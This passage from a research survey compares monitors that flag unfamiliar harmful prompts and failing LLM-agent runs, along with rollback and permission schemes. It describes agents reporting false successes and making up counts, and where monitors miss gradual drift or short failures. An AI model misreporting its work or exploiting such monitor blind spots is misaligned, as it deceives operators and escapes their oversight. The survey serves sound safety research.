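However, all the prompts in these two sets were harmful, and the safe prompts came from a separate dataset, so the test doesn't show whether T3 would flag a harmless question in Korean or Arabic. A detector that rejected everything not in English would have an AUROC close to 1 for every other language, and the Mahalanobis monitor that flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili would have looked excellent on this test. T3 also did well on the English prompts, so language can't be the whole explanation, but a difference between the datasets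 could be.

The over-refusal test has a similar limitation. Over-refusal means rejecting harmless requests, often because they look harmful. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on OR-Bench, a collection of such requests, and reported an AUROC of 0.934. The FPR95 was 22% for the Gaussian version and 25% for the other, better than DuoGuard's 44% but worse than the 15% of Llama Guard, another guard model. For this test, though, they refitted T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own safe prompts. The result therefore shows that T3 can learn to accept such requests from examples, much as the Swahili examples helped the Mahalanobis monitor, but not that a detector trained on ordinary prompts would accept them.

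Li and Zhan (2026) argue in *Safe Responses Matter* that judging the prompt alone causes over-refusal, because many models already answer a risky prompt with a refusal or a warning. Their monitor reads the model's internal activations to predict whether the reply will be harmful.

### Familiar prompts, familiar replies, familiar sources

The studies disagree partly because they treat different things as familiar. T3's main tests are on users' prompts and posts. In MOOD's scheming, sycophancy and controlling sets, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts and only the replies are unusual. A monitor given only the prompts would do no better on these sets than flagging at random, however good its features were.

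T3 can also check replies, but it did no better than chance at separating the preferred replies in HH-RLHF from the rejected ones. Ganguly and colleagues say this is because the preferred replies also contain a lot of toxic text and may differ from the rejected ones by a single word.

The two monitors also use different embeddings. T3's are general-purpose, and one of its three embedding models is designed for many languages, so a Swahili question and its English translation may have similar embeddings. The Mahalanobis monitor uses activations from a guard model, a language model trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations. That training raised the monitor's average recall for misbehaviour from 39.4% to 44.8%. The choice of embedding model also affects T3, whose AUROC on OffensEval fell from 0.994 to 0.891 in a test with a larger model.

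The most serious doubt about T3's results is that safe and harmful prompts came from different datasets, which differ in length, style, topic and format. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much such differences can help a detector. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations. One classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Six of the datasets in the main evaluation contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to know the label.

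A classifier for malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.996 when its test prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Standard methods for making classifiers more robust to new datasets didn't close the gap.

T3 trains only on safe prompts, so it learns to recognise its safe datasets but not harmful ones. Its safe test prompts usually come from those same safe datasets. In one test, Ganguly and colleagues took harmful prompts from WildGuardMix but safe prompts from their usual mixture, although WildGuardMix also contains prompts labelled harmless. In another, they defined mathematics as safe, and nearly all the detectors they tried could separate it from philosophy, literature and cooking, which are just as harmless.

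These tests suggest that T3's scores depend at least as much on a text's source and topic as on whether it is harmful. T3's poor result on BeaverTails also suggests that harmful text does not always look unusual.

### An experiment to decide between them

A simple test would be to train T3 on its usual English prompts and run it on MOOD's harmless Swahili conversations. If it flagged about as many as in English, its embeddings would depend little on language, and the false alarms in MOOD would probably come from the guard model's activations. If it flagged most of them, T3's results in other languages would be weak evidence that it detects harm.

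To find out whether T3 detects harm at all, researchers would need harmful and harmless prompts from the same sources, matched for language, topic and format. They would train on some sources and test on others, as *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) does with its jailbreak data, using four sources for training and five for testing. They would also fix the threshold in advance, keep harmful prompts as rare as in real use, and report false alarms separately for each new harmless source. Running both kinds of score on both kinds of embedding would show whether the score or the embedding makes the difference.

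If T3 still caught most harmful prompts and accepted harmless ones from new sources, its developers' explanation would be much more convincing. If it also rejected the harmless ones, it would be detecting new sources, which could still be useful for a chatbot limited to one topic.

### Ordinary outputs for unusual reasons

A conversation can look normal even when the model produced it in an abnormal way. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to find such cases by checking whether the model produced its output through an unusual internal process. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center introduced the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022).

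Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault with several cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict pictures of the diamond because the diamond will stay there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures can be identical, so looking at them doesn't reveal which is true. Christiano proposes finding the explanation for such predictions in cases without tampering, then testing whether the same explanation holds in each new case. Nobody has to understand the explanation, as long as a program can test it.

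Experiments so far mostly use simpler statistics of a model's activations. EleutherAI, a research group, created "quirky" language models for these experiments in 2023. EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes a model that learned to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a monitor has to detect which method the model used. Monitors did this well in early experiments.

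Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the detectors were only recognising the names. They replaced the two names with 16 names that called for accurate answers and 16 that called for the unreliable rule. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the accurate names and tested them on hard questions with 12 new names of each kind, so both the normal and the anomalous cases were unfamiliar in name and difficulty. This is close to the matched comparison that T3 lacks. With the extra names, detection became worse or stayed the same on every task but one.

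The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B and 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. It did almost as well on questions where both methods give the same answer, so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers. No detector worked on every model and task. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average AUROCs were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may be useful when the stakes are low but isn't ready for dangerous situations.

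Besides trusted data, the best detector learned from unlabelled test examples, including the anomalous ones. It wouldn't have that advantage in Christiano's vault. A developer could train a detector this way after anomalies had occurred many times, and use it to make them rarer. But a detector meant to stop the first theft has to learn from normal cases alone, and the detectors trained that way did modestly worse.

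## Language-model agents: is there an envelope to leave?

A language-model agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command, searching the web or sending an email, and reads the result before choosing the next. Researchers call the whole sequence a run, an episode or a trajectory. A familiarity monitor for agents needs some description of normal operation, comparable to an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds and heights at which it can fly safely. Researchers disagree about whether a general-purpose agent has such an envelope.

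### Too much training data, and too little of it public

The runway detector learned from 7,868 images, all taken inside a cone that its developers could describe in a few numbers. A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text (pretraining), so hardly any request is clearly outside its training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that pretraining is only the first of several stages. In the later stages, often called post-training, developers train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on data such as people's preferences between responses.

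An input can resemble the data from one stage of training but not another. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may be common in the pretraining text but absent from the instruction examples. The model has the knowledge it needs but may not follow the instruction. A single familiarity score would not distinguish this case from a question about an event after the training data ends, where the model follows the instruction but lacks the facts.

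As with chat assistants, people who build monitors often can't inspect the training data, because the model's developers keep it secret or describe only part of it. General-purpose agents are also open-ended in Wang and colleagues' sense, because nobody can list in advance all the ways their tasks might differ from the training data. A written operational design domain would have to be either very restrictive or contain almost no restrictions.

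The strongest practical objection is that people want agents to do new work. A proof of an open mathematical problem, for example, can't be in the training data. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper about halting agents, provides a small example. It proves new theorems about false alarms, and AI wrote versions of the proofs in Lean 4, a language that lets a program check every step. A monitor that stopped agents when the mathematics looked unfamiliar could have stopped this work. It would also have added little protection, since Lean rejects an invalid proof whether or not it resembles earlier ones. The researchers still had to check that the formal statements matched the paper's, which a proof checker can't do.

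Halting may also be the wrong response to an unfamiliar request. An agent asked about yesterday's news can search for it, and an agent asked for a twenty-digit multiplication can use a calculator. Wang and colleagues therefore propose systems that diagnose what is unfamiliar about an input, choose a response and check the result. Such a system can still decline the task or pass it to a human. Wang and colleagues argue against using one threshold with one fallback more than against monitoring, since their design also begins with a detector.

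### Why conduct may have a narrower envelope

Defenders of monitoring can answer that safe conduct depends on a smaller body of training data than general knowledge does. Feng and colleagues believe that models acquire most of their safety behaviour in post-training. Consistent with this view, their guard model often failed to recognise kinds of misbehaviour left out of its later training, even though pretraining text probably covered many of them. This is indirect evidence about how an agent would behave, because a guard model only classifies conversations.

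An agent can also take on a new subject while acting as it usually does. When working on an unsolved problem, it may only edit files and run a proof checker, as it did on a hundred solved ones. A monitor that tracks actions could let this work continue and still react if the agent started sending emails, which it had not done before.

An agent's mistakes can also do more harm than a chatbot's. A user can ignore a bad answer, but may not be able to recover a deleted database. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's state into what is in its context, which the operator can always cut back, and what it has changed in the outside world, which may be permanent. As with robotaxis, a larger possible harm justifies halting at a lower probability of error.

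The most practical reply is to draw the envelope around one deployment rather than the model's whole training history. An agent that handles refunds for one shop makes the same few kinds of request every day. Its operator has records of the agent's runs, even if the developer of the underlying model publishes nothing.

### A monitor that learns from healthy runs

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested this idea on 2,823 runs from three agent frameworks, three local models and one commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In many of the runs, Dubey injected a failure at a known step, for example by corrupting a tool's results or trapping the agent in a loop.

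After each step, the monitor records telemetry without reading the model's inner activations. In the basic version, the telemetry is 43 numbers. Of these, 32 summarise the text of the step, four describe how improbable the model's words were, and the rest describe the action, including its type, how long it took and whether it caused an error. A small network, fitted only to healthy runs, predicts the next step's telemetry from the steps before, and the size of its prediction error measures how surprising the step was. Scoring a step takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and collecting the telemetry typically adds 0.7 milliseconds.

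A single odd step means little, because healthy agents also hit errors and change approach. Dubey therefore uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Let *z*ₜ be the surprise at step *t*, measured in standard deviations above the healthy average. The sum starts at zero and then follows

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − κ),

where κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. In the invented run below, κ is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 4, and the agent begins to go wrong at step 5.

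| Step | Surprise *z* | Previous sum + *z* − 0.5 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.4, alarm |

No step here is extreme, so a monitor that judged each step alone, with a threshold of 3 standard deviations, would not have raised an alarm. The isolated surprise at step 2 has no lasting effect because the sum returns to zero one step later. The four moderate surprises in a row add up to an alarm.

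Dubey keeps separate sums for the text, the word probabilities and the action data, and compares the largest with the threshold. Averaging all 43 numbers first could mask a change in the four word-probability figures.

Because accumulation takes time, the monitor can miss short failures. In the example, the alarm comes on the fourth step of the failure, too late for a failure that does its damage in two steps. Dubey compared the accumulating monitor with a Mahalanobis distance that uses only the current step. When a run continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, the accumulating monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher. When three steps or fewer remained, the difference was only 9 points.

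Many failed runs end soon after the first decisive error. In AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs from another project, 61% ended within three steps of it. With false alarms limited to 5%, Dubey's monitor caught 4.8% of the failures in this collection, about as many as it would have caught by flagging 5% of runs at random. Its AUROC was 0.745, another case of a respectable AUROC alongside poor performance at a usable threshold.

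A very slow failure can also go undetected. If every step had a surprise of 0.4, the sum in the example would stay at zero, because each step is below the allowance. Dubey found that no monitor of this kind detected gradual drift away from the assigned goal, though abrupt changes of goal triggered alarms in 66% to 86% of cases in four of five datasets.

Detection also depended on the kind of failure. The monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops, depending on the dataset, but at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document. An agent that carefully reads the wrong document behaves much like one that reads the right document. Adding measurements of whether a result is well formed and relevant to the query raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%.

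### One envelope per model

The deployment-specific envelope did not transfer from one model to another. Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs by Qwen2.5 7B and used it on runs by Llama 3.1 8B, with the same task, tools and plan for injecting failures. The AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy runs by Llama, the AUROC was 0.885. The failures were therefore detectable, but the original calibration reflected what was normal for a different agent.

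An operator would therefore need to recalibrate after changing the model, and probably after other changes. Dubey warns that the healthy runs must come from the exact conditions of use, including the tools and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. The calculation takes 1.7 seconds, but collecting the runs takes longer, and someone has to establish that they were healthy. Dubey requires at least 15 runs. By the ranking argument for held-out scores, even a threshold at the highest of 15 scores gives the next healthy run a 1/16 chance, or about 6%, of causing a false alarm.

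This weakens the case for monitoring an agent more than the case for monitoring a camera, because a company may use the same camera network for years but replace the language model behind an agent several times a year. Just after each replacement, when the operator knows least about the new model's faults, the old envelope is useless and the new one is based on few runs.

### Failures that nobody injected

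Injected failures may be easier to detect than natural ones, since the experimenter decides what they look like. Dubey therefore collected 30 runs without injecting failures, at a high temperature to make mistakes more likely. Eleven of the runs failed. In seven the agent stopped without finishing, in three it made up a count, and in one it added material its sources didn't support.

With their existing calibration, the monitors caught only one of the three invented counts. Their AUROCs for the whole set were between 0.31 and 0.42, so they tended to score failed runs as more normal than successful ones. This is plausible for an agent that gives up quietly, because it does less that a monitor could score as abnormal. Dubey also calibrated the monitors on healthy runs at the same high temperature, but they still gave false alarms on 36% of healthy runs.

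A five-line check for whether the agent's last step contains an actual answer caught all seven unfinished runs and raised no false alarms. Dubey then wrote further checks that need no model of normal behaviour. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another confirms that the agent made every request the task required. On the same runs, the checks on totals caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 successful runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 11 of the 63 (17%). Adding the check on required requests brought the share of failures caught by the checks to 96%.

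Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in those runs, which gave them an advantage there. On 120 new runs, with the checks unchanged, the totals alone caught 54% of failures and both kinds together caught 93%, again without a false alarm in 64 successful runs. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. The checks also worked on Llama without recalibration.

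These checks work because a short program can recompute the tasks' answers. No such program exists for most open-ended research, and a run would still pass if a tool returned a wrong but plausible price, since the agent's total would match the tool's results. Within those limits, when an operator can write down what a correct run must contain, checking for that directly is more accurate than familiarity monitoring, which measures how unusual the run looks.

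### One per cent per step

A monitor that checks every step of an agent's run has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a healthy run has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Steps in the run | Healthy runs halted |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Steps in a real run resemble each other, so false alarms tend to cluster in fewer runs, and the monitor halts fewer healthy runs than it would if steps were independent. The operator can't work out how many fewer from the per-step alarm rate alone. If steps were independent, halting only 1% of healthy 100-step runs would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per step.

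Setting the threshold for whole runs, as some robot monitors do, avoids this problem. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) takes the highest score from each successful run and chooses a threshold that at most a share α of such runs should exceed. This works however the steps depend on each other. Because the threshold comes from a limited sample, the method also sets δ, the accepted probability that the real rate is above α.

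Their method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs. With fewer, the chance that no sampled run scored in the top α of all successful runs exceeds δ, so even the highest score in the sample might be too low a threshold. The minimum is 59 successful runs when α and δ are both 5%, and 299 when α is lowered to 1%. Dubey also sets thresholds on the highest score per run, but from much smaller samples.

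The guarantee covers runs that resemble those in the sample, including in length. Suppose each step of a healthy run has an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a false alarm. The monitor would then halt about 1% of healthy 20-step runs, but about 9.5% of healthy 200-step runs. An operator who starts giving the agent longer tasks will get more false alarms even if the agent behaves just as well at every step.

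Sadhuka and colleagues also describe a running measure of evidence that a run is failing, with a threshold that doesn't depend on the run's length. The evidence starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by how much more probable the latest score is in failing runs than in successful ones. In a successful run, the expected value of the evidence stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the run never ends. This bound holds only with the exact probabilities, which the researchers have to estimate from labelled runs, so they still calibrate the threshold on the highest values the evidence reaches in successful runs.

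### Four other ways to learn what failure looks like

Chen and colleagues' monitor, LeBet, accumulates evidence in a similar way, but it learns readable rules. They ran a coding agent on 300 real software faults and labelled each run as a success or a failure. From 180 of the runs, a search program assembled seven rules about events such as repeated failed actions and tool errors. At each step, each rule either fires or does not.

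With the reported settings, LeBet multiplies the evidence by about 1.07 on a step where a rule fires and by about 0.77 on a quiet step, so one quiet step cancels about four steps with a firing rule. It stops the run when the evidence reaches 100, which takes at least 73 steps. Unlike a CUSUM, the evidence has no floor, so a long good start counts in the agent's favour for the rest of the run. That is sensible for the intended use, abandoning hopeless coding attempts, but it would be a poor way to catch an agent that suddenly does something dangerous at step 200.

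On the other 120 runs, LeBet stopped 29 of 98 failures and 3 of 22 successes. This cut the number of tokens the agent processed by 34%. The false alarm rate of 13.6% comes from only 22 successful runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. Of the runs LeBet stopped, 91% were failures, but so were 82% of all 120 runs.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) used no natural failures for training. Its network learned from 5,752 good plans to match each plan to its task and to reconstruct the sequence of steps. Poor matches and poor reconstructions count as anomalies. Advani chose the anomaly threshold using other good plans into which GPT-5 had inserted faults. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relied more heavily on synthetic faults. It fine-tuned a small language model on tens of thousands of runs, half of them with an inserted error, to identify the faulty runs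 and the step at which each went wrong.

In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on labelled successes and failures. During training, they repeatedly made small changes to the model's weights that worsened its predictions, and trained it to predict correctly despite those changes.

The table sets the five monitors side by side. The tests used different agents and different failures, so the rows don't form a ranking.

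| Monitor | Learns from | Failures caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey | Healthy runs of one deployment | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | Labelled successes and failures | 30% | 14% |
| Advani | Good plans; synthetic faults for the threshold | 91% of synthetic faults | about 5% (calculated) |
| Liu and colleagues | Good runs and synthetic faults | 82% of synthetic faults | about 17% (calculated) |
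| Zhang and colleagues | Labelled successes and failures | 95% (fixed) | 32% to 53% |

Advani doesn't state a false alarm rate, but the test had 836 faulty and 1,000 good plans, so the reported precision of 94% and recall of 91% imply about 50 false alarms. TrajAD's false alarm rate of 17% follows from a precision of 83% and a recall of 82% on equal numbers of good and faulty runs, if both figures refer to the faulty ones.

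Trajectory Guard also caught 86% and 92% of the bad runs in two outside collections. Neither collection included good runs, so these figures, like T3's results on foreign-language prompts, don't show how often the method would reject good ones. The method also gets worse as plans get longer. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more. Advani attributes this to compressing every plan, whatever its length, into 128 numbers, which makes long but valid plans look wrong.

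TrajAD was trained on mathematics, reasoning, coding and web tasks. It detected faults in one kind of task absent from its training, tasks with simulated physical actions, almost as well as a version trained on them. But about a third of its synthetic faults are only inefficiencies, such as a needless detour on the way to a correct result. Halting an agent for a detour prevents no harm, and an agent doing research may need many detours.

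### Halfway through a task

A stopped robotaxi stands in one place, but a stopped agent can leave its work in a state that nobody planned for. For example, an online shop's agent might move 10,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each one from the old database after copying it. If a monitor halts the agent after 6,000 records, neither database is complete, and the shop's website may fail for more than half of its customers. Either finishing the job or never starting it would have avoided this problem.

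The obvious fallback is rollback. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a return to an earlier checkpoint, together with compensating actions for anything the agent has already done to the outside world. For the database, the system would copy the 6,000 records back. For a payment, it would issue a refund, though the customer would still have been without the money for a time. A sent email can't be undone, and the best available compensation may be a follow-up email.

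Deleting the latest steps from the agent's context leaves its files and messages untouched. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that system checkpoints restored local files in cases where rewinding the conversation had failed. A complete rollback also has to remove notes from the abandoned attempt from the agent's long-term memory, or the agent may later reload them and act on them.

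The means to undo or hold back an agent's actions must be in place before the alarm. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of any file or database entry just before the agent overwrites or deletes it. The operator can hold actions that affect outside systems in a queue until they have been checked. Few systems are ready for this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that undoing outside effects such as payments was rarer still. Most systems also don't record which information led to which decisions, so an operator who discovers that a stored fact was false has no list of actions to undo.

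Rollback also has to return the agent to a point before the real mistake. Otherwise, the agent tries again with the mistake still in its history. TrajAD identified the faulty step and described the fault correctly in 54% of cases.

A second attempt can work well if the agent restarts from the right step. Dubey returned flagged runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered information and let it continue. Retrying alone fixed 16% of the failed runs. Telling the agent which check it had failed fixed 45%, and supplying the values that the check had found did no better, at 36%. Over all 120 runs, the success rate rose from 52% to 73%, and the retries spoiled no correct runs because the checks hadn't flagged any. A monitor with a 17% false alarm rate would have sent many correct runs back and might have spoiled some.

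Retrying didn't help when the tools were at fault, because the agent received the same broken result again. When the agent was stuck in a loop, the useful intervention was to end the run after 10 steps instead of 30.

Some designs leave the decision to the agent. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can use a rollback tool when it stops making progress or finds that an assumption was wrong. It then returns to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. This approach adds little overhead and needs no threshold, but it can't help with a mistake the agent doesn't notice.

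### Asking first, and permissions that don't depend on a score

Asking a human before acting avoids the half-finished state. As with the game-playing agents and their mentor, the difficulty is asking at the right moment. A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful here, because a needless question does less harm than a needless halt.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for false successes, which are runs that the agent reports as successful although it has failed. When the detector flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were wrong. For 1,000 runs reported as successful, a reviewer would check the 100 flagged runs, find 50 false successes and miss about 19. The paper recommends using the detector to choose which runs a person should review, and advises against letting it act alone.

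Fixed permissions don't depend on a score. If the refund agent has no access to the customer database, it can't delete the records, however strange or ordinary its behaviour looks. *Parallax* recommends a rule of this type, under which irreversible actions on outside systems always require human approval. Like the braking-distance check for cars, such a rule works the same way on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so it doesn't stop an agent from doing new mathematics.

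A permitted action can still be the wrong one. The refund agent needs permission to issue refunds, and with that permission it can send one to the wrong customer. A familiarity monitor could help by picking out the permitted but irreversible actions that the agent should ask about first.

Checking only irreversible steps would also reduce the number of false alarms in a run. If 3 steps in a 100-step run are irreversible and the monitor has a 1% false alarm rate per step, it interrupts about 3% of healthy runs instead of about 63%. It would never interrupt an agent that only writes proofs and runs a checker, however new the agent's ideas were, because none of those steps is irreversible.

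This depends on knowing in advance which actions are irreversible. *Revisable by Design* treats irreversibility as a property of the tools, which the operator can determine before the run starts. This is easy for a tool that does one thing, such as issuing a refund, but much harder for a command line, where one command lists the files in a folder and another erases them. The agent can also write a script in one step and run it in the next.

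Some harm also comes from steps that look harmless one at a time. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, so the monitor would skip that step. If the agent later emails a summary of the file to a supplier, the email may look like any other unless the monitor has tracked what the agent read.
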